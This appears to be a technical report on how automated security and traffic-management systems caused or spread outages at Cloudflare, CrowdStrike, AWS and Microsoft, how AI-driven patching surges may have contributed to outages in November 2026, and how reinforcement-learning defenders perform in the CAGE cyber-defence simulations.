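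Some services now send changes to free customers first, so those customers bear more of the risk. Cloudflare's staff use the company's own products to reach the systems they would have to repair in an outage. To reduce this dependence, Cloudflare set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April 2026.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible because both produced obvious errors within minutes. But a file that gave bad bot scores to the customers of one small website might produce no unusual errors. Kaspersky's poisoned spam filter passed its ordinary quality checks for a similar reason.

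### Why data escapes the checks on code

CrowdStrike correctly emphasises that Rapid Response Content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but this data determines which parts of the code run. In all three incidents, the software had passed its tests despite containing a bug, and a new file or setting triggered the bug for the first time. Testing software with its current data therefore gives only limited assurance that it will handle new data correctly.

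Engineers also tend to trust data that their own systems produce. A company would write its software to reject an outside file that was too long or badly formed, but Cloudflare did not take this precaution with its feature file. One of its first decisions after the November outage was to check its own configuration files as strictly as anything a user submits.

Releasing new defence data to a few machines first adds little delay, because it doesn't take long to catch a crash. In December, Cloudflare's automated alerts led it to declare an incident three minutes after the faulty change. Suppose a company sends each new file to 1% of its machines, waits ten minutes, and sends it to the rest only if the first group is still working. Most of its machines then get the file ten minutes later. Companies that release data everywhere at once usually do so because attackers change their methods quickly,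 but a ten-minute delay will rarely matter.

Sending CrowdStrike's update to only 1% of the machines it affected would still have crashed 85,000 computers, so the first group to receive an update should be much smaller, preferably the company's own computers. The company also has to count the machines that stop reporting, because a crashed computer can't send an error message.

Ten minutes is far too short to catch a false positive that doesn't cause a crash. If a new pattern causes the sensor to block an accounting program that a few firms run at the end of each month, nobody may complain for weeks. For such errors, a designer has to choose between speed and safety. The choice may reasonably differ between a pattern that only raises an alert and one that stops a program.

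### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had outages in mid-November 2026. After the Microsoft 365 outage on Thursday 12 November, a fault in the air traffic control system grounded all US flights for several hours on Friday. On Monday, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts and United Airlines delayed flights. Apple's payment service and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also failed.

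*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a report in *The Washington Sun* that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had caused the outages. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people familiar with the conversations. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a congressional official as saying that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

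The public evidence varies a good deal from one outage to the next.

| Organisation | Its public explanation | Public link to patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in an "on-premise hardware system", with no cyberattack | A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, speaking of "banking outages" in general |
| NSA | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | The same spokesperson, who named the NSA |
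| Bank of America | Security patching in response to AI | Its chief executive, speaking of recent banking glitches in general |
| United Airlines | An internal system outage | General statements about the whole run of outages |

Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report the bank's explanation in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*. The bank's spokesman added that other banks were affected only when they dealt with Chase, and Bussewitz and Sweet found that Bank of America's own services were working that Monday. However, *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026), which quotes Warner's spokesperson, lists Bank of America among the banks that had outages that week.

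The clearest statement from a named executive came on 24 November, when Brian Moynihan blamed real-time AI security patching for the recent glitches, according to Betz (2026) in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. A month earlier, Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, had reported that the bank took on temporary staff to work through fixes for flaws found by AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos. According to Forlini, 3,000 permanent staff were doing the same work.

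Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check, rates the newspaper's account as misleading on the grounds that the official explanations contradict it. This goes too far, because both accounts could be true. Installing patches is an ordinary part of maintenance, and a patch can introduce a software bug. But the official explanations don't confirm the newspaper's account either, since neither the bank nor the NSA publicly mentioned a patch for a flaw that AI had found.

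*Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, attributed much of the disruption from the outages, but not necessarily all of it, to preemptive patching and configuration changes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed new technology running on very old computer systems, a broader explanation than patching. Stanciuc reports that most of the organisations blamed upgrades that had gone wrong and that administration officials denied any connection between the outages. The officials could be right even if patching was the main cause, because many organisations under the same pressure can make separate mistakes.

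The headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) is stronger than this evidence supports. AI models found flaws, and people hurried to fix them. None of these accounts establishes that an AI system wrote the failed patches or installed them without human approval.

### Patching at once or testing first

Even careful organisations will have more outages if they install more patches. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious fault and a company needs them all. The chance of at least one serious fault that month is 16% with 170 fixes (1 − 0.999^170) and 75% with 1,400 (1 − 0.999^1,400). Few companies use every Microsoft product, so the real number of fixes would be lower. But the same staff would have about one-eighth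 as much time to test each one, which would raise the risk per fix.

Delay has a cost too, because attackers may use the flaw while the company tests the fix. If testing takes T days, let r be the chance per day that somebody exploits the flaw and L the loss if they do. Let q be the amount by which testing reduces the chance of an outage, and C the cost of an outage. Testing first is worthwhile when

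q × C > r × T × L

For example, if testing a patch for two days reduces the chance that it causes a $10 million outage from 2% to 0.5%, the tests save $150,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $50 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening each day, waiting two days costs $100,000 on average, so a company should test first. If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily chance is 1%, waiting costs $1 million and the company should install the patch at once.

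The formula treats r as known, but people in the industry disagree about its size. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that anxiety about a "theoretical risk" of a breach was driving the rush to patch. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance replied in effect that the risk is real, because attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities before staff have tested every update. He compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. The comparison works for a flaw that attackers can reach from the internet, but it is less convincing for one in an isolated internal system, where r may be close to zero and a failed patch could still stop the business.

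A company can often put a temporary defence in front of a vulnerable system while it tests the patch. Cloudflare was doing this for its customers when it extended its firewall to catch attacks on the React flaw, but its December outage shows that adding such a defence can also go wrong. Where a service runs on several interchangeable machines, staff can patch one, watch it under real traffic, and switch it off if it fails. It also helps to know beforehand how to remove a patch from a machine that will no longer start.

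How much to invest in such methods depends partly on how long the surge lasts. Steinhauer expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, expects more advanced models to keep finding new ones. A bank can get through a short peak with temporary staff, but if the surge continues it will need permanent ways to test, stage and reverse hundreds of patches a month.

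## Automatic traffic management that caused or spread outages

CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's outages began when new data or settings exposed a hidden bug. In two other cloud outages, automatic systems for directing traffic took actions they had taken many times before. These actions caused Amazon's outage in October 2025 and spread Microsoft's in November 2026. Nobody had attacked either company.

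Traffic management follows the same loop as an automated defence. It observes which machines seem healthy, decides where users should go, and sends them there.

### How Amazon's DNS automation worked

A program that connects to a service by name must first look up the service's numerical address in DNS. If the record for that name is empty, the program can't connect, even if the service's machines are working.

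The DNS record that failed belonged to DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says that services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. These records have to change whenever AWS adds capacity or a machine breaks, so AWS automated the updates.

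It divided the job between two programs. The DNS Planner monitored DynamoDB's load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers, and regularly produced a new plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic for each of the service's names, or "endpoints", and in what proportions. The DNS Enactor applied the plans by changing the DNS records. Three Enactors ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates could continue if one failed.

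An Enactor checked only once, before it began applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through the endpoints, retrying whenever another Enactor was updating the same endpoint. This usually finished quickly, so the check was still valid at the end.

### How the record became empty

Late on 19 October, one Enactor fell far behind while retrying several endpoints. The table shows what followed, with invented plan numbers.

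| Step | Event | Plan in force at DynamoDB's main endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts applying it | 99 |
| 2 | A falls behind while the Planner produces plans 101 to 150 | 99 |
| 3 | Enactor B applies plan 150 to every endpoint | 150 |
| 4 | B starts a clean-up of very old plans; meanwhile A reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 100 | 100 |
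| 5 | B's clean-up deletes plan 100 | None, so the record is empty |

Enactor A's observation was correct when A made it but out of date by the time A acted on it. To guard against two Enactors updating an endpoint at the same time, AWS made each update a single transaction, so an endpoint could never end up with a mix of two plans. Plan 100 was old but complete and valid, so its transaction went through.

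The clean-up relied on a similar assumption, that a plan many generations old could not be in use. Without the clean-up, DynamoDB would have run on an outdated list of load balancers, most of which probably still worked, until the next plan corrected the list.

After the clean-up deleted the plan in force, no Enactor could apply a later one. AWS says the deletion left the system in an "inconsistent state" but doesn't explain exactly what blocked the updates. Perhaps the Enactors could no longer compare a new plan with the previous one. Having three Enactors didn't help, because they all ran the same logic. Having more than one also made the fault possible, since the error required one Enactor to overtake another.

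### Why the outage outlasted the repair

Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by hand less than two hours later. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | DynamoDB's record becomes empty and new connections fail |
| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers trace the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records |
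| 1:15 am | Temporary measures reconnect some internal services and repair important internal tools |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the records |
| 2:40 am | Customers can connect again, as old copies of the record expire |
| 5:28 am | New virtual machines begin to start again |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 pm | The virtual machine service recovers fully |
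| 2:20 pm | AWS's main period of disruption ends |

Most of the delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management system holds a "lease" on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Virtual machines that were already running carried on, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

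When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, which kept the system too busy to complete any. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, after trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected management machines, which cleared the queues.

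Because of the next backlog, EC2 was starting new virtual machines before their network settings had reached them. As a result, an automatic health check sometimes failed these machines and the load balancers in front of them even though they were working. The system removed them from DNS, then put them back when the next check passed. This switching overloaded the health checks, and the resulting delays triggered a larger automatic response that took load-balancing capacity in whole data-centre groups out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, and engineers ended it nearly three hours later by switching off the automatic response.

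Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the failure interrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and disabled the messaging service Signal for hours. Customers also couldn't open support cases with AWS until 2:40 am. AWS had designed its support site to bypass a subsystem that checks account details if that subsystem failed to respond. The bypass didn't cover invalid responses, so when the subsystem returned invalid data that night, the site shut out legitimate customers.

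AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, to test EC2's recovery process at scale, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long.

### The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage

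Microsoft 365 is a package of online office services that includes Exchange Online, which handles email for organisations. Users reach Exchange Online through gateways, servers that accept their connections and pass them on. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026) attributes the outage of 12 and 13 November to a latent Windows defect on these gateways. The defect was in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows.

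Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update. It caused "lock contention", in which a server's processor cores have to wait because a lock allows only one core at a time to use a shared piece of data. A server with more cores can suffer more, because more of them compete for the same lock. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that Microsoft's load tests missed the problem because they had concentrated on weaker servers with fewer cores. On the more powerful servers that handled real traffic, the contention could exhaust processor time and memory until the server stopped responding.

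The defect appeared only when three conditions combined. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had about 16% more work (1 ÷ 0.86). The final report attributes this to planned maintenance, but the preliminary report, according to Constantin, attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had also moved from another gateway to Exchange Online's about fifteen hours before the outage. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak.

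Microsoft says the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. That may well be true, but it also means Microsoft based those limits on more capacity than the servers had.

### How rerouting spread the failure

When a gateway server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to the others. The servers were failing because of load, so rerouting, which is the right response to a broken server, pushed the remaining servers closer to failure each time. Within two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive.

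Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses traffic data from many broadband providers to trace the collapse. It began in Santiago and Chicago shortly before 17:35 UTC, reached most of Canada and the United States in about eight minutes, and had spread to Brazil, India and London by 17:52. After an hour, Exchange traffic worldwide was down 84%. Microsoft partitions its network to contain regional failures, but Charles Lamanna, the executive who published its explanation, acknowledged that the partitions "did not stop the cascading failure".

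Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Office apps could switch to other gateways, and Infoblox saw their traffic follow its normal daily pattern. Exchange Online had no other route. The final report still lists Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and Exchange Online as affected, along with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and several security and management products. Some features of the other services depended on Exchange Online, so near-normal traffic doesn't prove that everything worked.

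The outage also weakened Microsoft's email defences. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes the technology site Neowin on the final report. A feature that removes malicious messages after delivery ran late because it couldn't get updated threat information. Safe Links, which checks web links when a user clicks on them, also had trouble, and some users may have seen a "Skip verification" option, depending on their organisation's policy. Organisations that allowed this option were in effect letting each user decide whether the check should fail open.

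Accounts of the outage's length differ by several hours. Microsoft counts the impact from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, or 23 hours and 50 minutes. Infoblox counts nearly 18 hours, from the collapse at 17:35 to the first broad recovery at about 11:20. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) also reports nearly 18 hours for one organisation, whose mail began arriving again at about 10:00. Microsoft's longer figure probably includes periods at the start and end when the service was failing for only some users.

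### A worked example of cascading overload

Suppose ten servers each run at 85% of capacity, so together they carry 8.5 servers' worth of work. If one fails, the load on the other nine rises to about 94%, which they can handle. If two fail, the load on the other eight rises to 8.5 ÷ 8, or about 106%. If this overload causes more servers to fail, each failure makes the next more likely by raising the load on the rest, to about 121% after the third failure and 142% after the fourth.

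In general, N servers running at a load u can lose k of their number safely only if

N × u ÷ (N − k) ≤ c

where c is the highest load at which a server still works. With ten servers and c = 100%, surviving two failures requires a normal load of 80% or less.

A latent defect can make servers fail at a lower load than planners expect. Suppose ten servers each run at 75% of capacity. Without a defect, they could survive two failures, because the remaining eight would run at 94%. But if a defect freezes any server that goes above 80%, a single failure raises the other nine to 83% and they all freeze.

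The operator of the ten servers at 85% has several choices when two of them fail.

| Response | Load on the remaining eight | Share of requests refused or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute all the traffic | 106%, then rising as more fail | Possibly all |
| Reroute it, but refuse whatever would take a server above 95% | 95% | 11% |
| Don't reroute | 85% | 20% |

The second response is called load shedding. The eight servers handle 7.6 servers' worth of work and turn away the other 0.9. The operator can also choose what to turn away. During its outage, AWS did this with Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. It held back work that could wait so that requests needing an immediate answer could go first.

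Refusing to reroute loses nearly twice as many requests as load shedding, but it is safer when nobody knows why the servers failed. Load shedding works only if the limit is right. A 95% limit would not have saved servers that froze at 80%. And if a particular kind of request was crashing the servers, rerouting would send it to the healthy ones. If a few servers fail in quick succession after receiving rerouted traffic, there is good reason to stop rerouting until somebody has investigated.

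### Why repaired servers failed again

People and programs that can't connect usually try again. Infoblox found that connection attempts to Exchange Online rose to as much as 68% above the expected level, while responses fell to about 73% below it. If attempts rose by 68% in the ten-server example, the load would need 14.3 servers, or 143% of capacity even with all ten repaired.

Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the overload keeps the system down after its original cause has gone. EC2's queue of expired leases was the same sort of problem. At Microsoft, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back, and the automated recovery process could not handle so many failures at once.

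Microsoft also couldn't quickly reverse the faulty change with its usual tools, because the change was several months old. Engineers instead wrote a new update that restored the old Windows code path. They applied it in large batches, sometimes to more than half of a region at a time, rather than in the small stages of a normal rollout, because a few repaired gateways on their own would probably have failed again immediately under the waiting traffic.

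Operators can also recover by letting clients back in gradually, as AWS did when it limited requests to EC2. Well-designed clients help by waiting longer after each failed attempt and adding a random delay, so that they don't all return together. Operators can't count on this, because other companies write many of the clients.

Exchange Online also had a large backlog of undelivered mail. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft set its servers to keep trying to deliver each message for 48 hours instead of 24. All the queued business mail eventually arrived. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired and bounced, but Microsoft did not say how many.

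Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began, and the company promised better automated notices by the end of 2026. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes that the planned repairs continue into 2027 and that some have no date yet. A second route for Exchange Online, or partitions that hold under load, would do more to limit a similar outage than faster notices.

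### Checking at the moment of action

The direct remedy for a stale observation is to check again at the moment of action. In the Amazon example, Enactor A should have sent an instruction such as "apply plan 100 only if the plan now in force is older than 100". The DNS system would have compared the numbers and made the change in one indivisible step. With plan 150 in force, it would have rejected the instruction. A separate check just before the change would be weaker, because another Enactor could still apply a different plan between the check and the change.

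Network defences can also carry out commands after conditions have changed. Suppose a defence issues a command at 9:00 to isolate the laptop at a certain internal address, but a backlog delays it until 9:20. By then the network may have given that address to another laptop. The command should identify the machine itself rather than its address, and the defence should confirm that the reason for isolating it still holds.

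### Keeping the last working configuration

The clean-up should have confirmed that a plan was out of use before deleting it, with the check and the deletion again done in one step. A simpler rule would also have prevented the outage: no automatic process may leave a live service with an empty address record. Designers can apply this rule without foreseeing how the record might become empty. Similarly, Cloudflare's machines now keep the previous file if they can't read a new one.

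An old configuration may send traffic to machines that no longer exist, or to one that an intruder has taken over, so a person should be able to override the rule. For an ordinary service, though, a partly outdated address list is nearly always better than an empty one.

### Limiting how much can move at once

AWS's promised limit on removing capacity addresses the faulty health checks. Suppose all ten servers behind a load balancer fail their checks at once, but nine are working. Removing all ten loses every request, while leaving them in place loses about 10%. If the checks are right and all ten are broken, leaving them in place does almost no harm, because there is nowhere else to send the traffic. Automatic removal should therefore stop when the remaining servers could no longer carry the load. Many simultaneous failures are also a sign that the check itself may be broken.

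The limit should also apply to the receiving side. Before moving traffic, the system should check the destination's spare capacity and move no more than that. Microsoft's case shows how hard this is, because the gateways' real capacity was lower than tests suggested. The system can avoid needing an accurate figure in advance by moving traffic in small steps and stopping if the destination slows down. But this leaves users of the failed server waiting longer, and in a cascade that takes minutes, each step may have to be very short.

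A fixed cap can also block a necessary move. If a fire destroys a data centre, all its traffic has to move to other sites at once. An operator can prepare for that by reserving enough capacity there and letting a named person lift the cap.

### A manual route that still works

Engineers had to end both outages by hand, so they needed access that didn't depend on the broken system. AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could finish restoring DynamoDB, and some customers couldn't sign in to their AWS control panels until 1:25 am. A separate login, a copy of the last good configuration stored elsewhere, and written instructions for applying it would speed up manual recovery. Staff also need to practise using them, since EC2's recovery stalled partly for lack of a procedure.

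Manual controls should let operators turn off one automatic action without turning off the whole service. AWS could do this for its load balancers, and doing so restored the capacity that the health checks had removed. However, staff must then do the work that the automation did. AWS's staff could correct one DNS record by hand, but they could hardly maintain the hundreds of thousands of records in each region that way for long.

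## Reinforcement-learning defenders in the CAGE simulations

A defender that learns by trial and error can't practise on a live network, because it would make thousands of harmful mistakes before it became useful. Researchers therefore train such defenders in simulators. One of the most widely used is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. It is the basis of the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, public competitions to build the best automated defender of a simulated network.

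The first CAGE challenge dates from 2021, according to Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, which announced the second, CAGE 2, in 2022. The third involved a network of drones, and in *CAGE Challenge 4* several defenders protect a military base. Most research still uses CAGE 2.

### The CAGE 2 network

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that supports a factory. The network has 13 machines in three groups: five user machines; an "enterprise" group of three servers and the defender's own machine; and four operational machines, including the server that keeps the factory running.

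The attacker starts with full control ("root" access) of one user machine, and the defender can't evict it from there. To spread, the attacker must discover other machines, find out what services they run, exploit a weakness to get in as an ordinary user, and then gain root access. Once it has root access on the operational server, it can disrupt the factory.

Three attackers follow fixed rules. "B-line" is given the network's layout and takes the shortest path to the operational server. "Meander" explores one group of machines at a time. "Sleep" does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

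At each step the defender receives two facts about every machine. One is whether the attacker has just scanned or exploited it, and the other is how much access the attacker seems to have (none, unknown, user or root). The defender then picks one action:

| Lever | Effect | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Checks the whole network broadly | None |
| Analyse | Examines one machine closely | None |
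| Place a decoy | Adds a fake service, which usually costs the attacker at least two steps | None |
| Remove | Evicts an attacker with user access, but fails against root | None |
| Restore | Returns a machine to a clean state, whatever access the attacker had | 1 point |

Counting each type of decoy and each target separately, and the option of doing nothing, there are 145 possible actions. After each step, the simulator calculates the reward:

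r = −0.1 × (H − 1) − V − B − 10 × I

H is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has root, and V is the number of servers on which it has root. B is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server; otherwise each is 0. The formula subtracts 1 from H so that the defender isn't penalised for the machine the attacker holds from the start, which makes a perfect score zero.

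Over 100 steps, the best entry against B-line lost about 11 points. Against Meander, the best lost about 17 and the weakest about 68. Almost all entries lost no points against Sleep. Quite different strategies did well. One leading defender mostly analysed machines and removed the attacker before it could escalate, and two others relied on decoys.

The most successful type of entry combined several defenders, each trained against one attacker, with a selector that identified which attacker was present. This design suits a competition with known opponents, but it offers less assurance to a company whose next attacker may resemble none of them.

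### The formal problem

The defender can't observe the whole network, so its task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a report on a November 2025 workshop of 25 experts, defines a POMDP by seven symbols, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ).

- S is the set of possible states. A state s includes everything relevant about the network at one moment, such as which machines the attacker controls and where the decoys are.
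- A is the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves from state s to state s′ when the defender takes action a. It includes the effect of whatever the attacker does in that step.
- R is the set of possible rewards, and r_t is the reward at step t.
- Ω is the set of observations the defender can receive.
- O(o | s′, a) is the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′.
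- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Training searches for a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action, with the highest expected value of

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ × r_{t+2} + γ² × r_{t+3} + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common setting, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one (0.99^100). Accepting a small penalty now can therefore be worthwhile if it prevents a disruption much later.

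Because it doesn't know the state, a defender can keep a belief b(s), the probability it gives to each state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' theorem:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum runs over every earlier state s, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. CAGE 2 has too many states to compute this exactly. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, approximated the belief with a particle filter, which tracks a sample of possible states, and beat the top method on the public leaderboard. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) proves that optimal strategies exist under the simulator's rules, attackers and penalties, and gives a search method that converges on one.

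### Restore now or investigate first

Suppose the defender thinks there is a probability p that the attacker is on a particular machine. Restoring the machine now incurs a 1-point penalty whether or not the attacker is there. Alternatively, the defender can run Analyse in this step and restore the machine in the next step only if Analyse finds the attacker.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the analysis is always correct and that an attacker on the machine has root by the end of the first step. The second assumption is realistic for CAGE 2, where escalation never fails once the attacker has got in. On an enterprise server, investigating loses no points if the server is clean. If the server is compromised, the defender loses 1 point for the step in which the attacker held it and 1 for the restore. If p is the probability of compromise, investigating loses 2p points on average.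 Restoring immediately loses 1 point, so investigating is better if p is below 50%.

| Suspected machine | Cost of investigating if the attacker is there | Investigate first if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| User machine | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 91% |
| Enterprise server | 1 + 1 = 2 | 50% |
| Operational server, with the attacker ready to disrupt it | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 | 8% |

These thresholds come from the earlier rule for when blocking is worthwhile, b / (b + m), where b = 1 is the penalty for an unnecessary restore and m is the penalty for the damage done during one step's delay. The attacker may also use the delay to spread. If it has a 10% chance of taking an enterprise server from the user machine, which would lose the defender a further 2 points, m rises by an average of 0.2 and the first threshold falls from 91% to 77%.

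Remove is often better than both. Suppose the defender has just seen an exploit succeed on a server, and q is the probability that the attacker already has root. If the attacker has only user access, Remove works and the defender loses no points. If the attacker has root, Remove fails, and the defender loses 1 point for the compromised server and 1 for restoring it in the next step. The average loss is therefore 2q. An exploit in CAGE 2 has only a small chance of giving root directly, so a defender that reacts at once should nearly always choose Remove. If it reacts one step later, it will probably have to restore the server.

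The thresholds are sensible only if the penalties they are based on are sensible. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, point out that the penalty for one restore equals the penalty for leaving a user machine under the attacker's control for ten steps. This encourages a defender to neglect user machines, although the attacker has to pass through them to reach the servers. The penalty for restoring is also the same 1 point for a laptop as for the server that runs the factory, although restoring the server would be more disruptive.

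### Changing the levers

In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) gave the CAGE 2 defender three actions that human staff commonly use. Patch makes attacks on a machine more likely to fail. Isolate disconnects a machine from the network, and Unisolate reconnects it. They removed the decoys, arguing that an organisation should set these up in advance, and removed Monitor as a choice because the simulator already runs it after every step.

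Each machine has a patch score, which is the probability that an exploit or escalation attempt against it fails. The score starts at 0. Each patch raises it by 0.3, and each attempt lowers it by 0.35 to represent what the attacker learns. A defender that patches an unpatched machine once before every attack therefore spends all its time patching and never raises the score above 0.3. Real patches don't wear off like this, although attackers do find other weaknesses.

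Isolation has a penalty of 0.2 for a user machine, 0.4 for an enterprise machine and 0.5 for an operational one. An isolated attacker can't spread or cause disruption, but it stays on the machine and can resume once the machine is reconnected. The defender must therefore still use Remove or Restore. If the penalty applies at every step, isolating a user machine for five steps incurs the same total penalty as restoring it. If it applies only once, the defender has little reason to reconnect the machine.

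Tholl and colleagues compared two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probability of each action in small, limited steps. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the long-term value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. They tried 162 combinations of settings for PPO and 486 for DQN, running each combination five times for 150 episodes. Over the last ten episodes, the best PPO defender averaged −48 and the best DQN defender −108. Some runs may have ended before the defender had finished learning.

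After further tuning, PPO learned about equally well in the original simulator and the extended one. This shows that a defender can learn to use more realistic actions, but not that those actions protect the network better, because the two simulators have different penalties and scoring scales. An improvement from −200 to −50 in the original simulator corresponds to one from about 4 to 61 in the extended one.

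Bates and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which an attacker spreads along a chain of 2 to 50 machines. One group of defenders could only scan or restore, and another could also place decoys. When the defender moved first and received a point for every step without a compromise, decoys cut the average number of compromised machines from 5.1 to 0.3. The defender with decoys placed one in 99 steps out of 100.

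When the attacker moved first, the average was 0.9 with or without decoys. Adding decoys made some defenders worse. With a more complicated reward and the attacker still moving first, the average rose from 3.8 without decoys to 5.7 with them, perhaps because the defender had more choices to learn about.

Some of the defender's actions in the original CAGE 2 simulator didn't work as described either. *CybORG++* (2024) lists a decoy that the simulator treated as a different one, another that the defender couldn't remove, and inconsistencies in how the simulator calculated the reward. A defender trained in that simulator may have learned to work around bugs that real networks don't have.

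### Simpler rewards, and their risks

CAGE 2 uses a "dense" reward, with a penalty for nearly everything that can go wrong. Bates and colleagues compared such rewards with "sparse" ones, which give a signal only in a few situations. Because each defender had a different reward, the researchers compared them by counting compromised machines.

They also counted machines that the attacker took and the defender recovered within a single step. The usual score excludes these because the simulator calculates it only at the end of each step. They trained 25 defenders for each reward and setting, and tested each for 1,000 episodes.

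In Yawning Titan, with decoys available, the differences were large.

| Reward at each step | Average number of compromised machines |
|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.0 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.7 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 6.2 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.3 |
| −1 only if all machines are compromised | 10.3 |

The last reward fails because a defender that improves rarely loses the whole network, so it stops receiving any signal. Rewarding a clean network works because every episode begins with one, so the defender receives the reward immediately and only has to learn how to keep receiving it.

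The order of moves also mattered. The best reward averaged 4.5 when the order was random, which sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row, and 0.9 when the attacker always moved first. Real attackers don't take turns, so results from a fixed order are probably too optimistic.

The CAGE 2 experiments used MiniCAGE, a faster version with the bugs fixed, and the B-line attacker. The sparse reward here was +1 for each step in which the attacker was still in the user group and no machine was compromised, presumably not counting the one where the attacker starts.

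| Result | Sparse reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| The same figure in the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Times the attacker had root on the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Times it had root on an enterprise machine | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Times it had root on a user machine | 20.64 | 4.20 |
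| Restores per 100 steps | 66 | 86 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce better and less risky defenders. The CAGE 2 results support "better" but not "less risky". Defenders trained with the sparse reward kept the attacker among the user machines most of the time, but their bad cases were worse than with the standard reward, and the attacker disrupted the factory about nine times as often. An owner who cares mainly about the factory might well prefer the standard reward.

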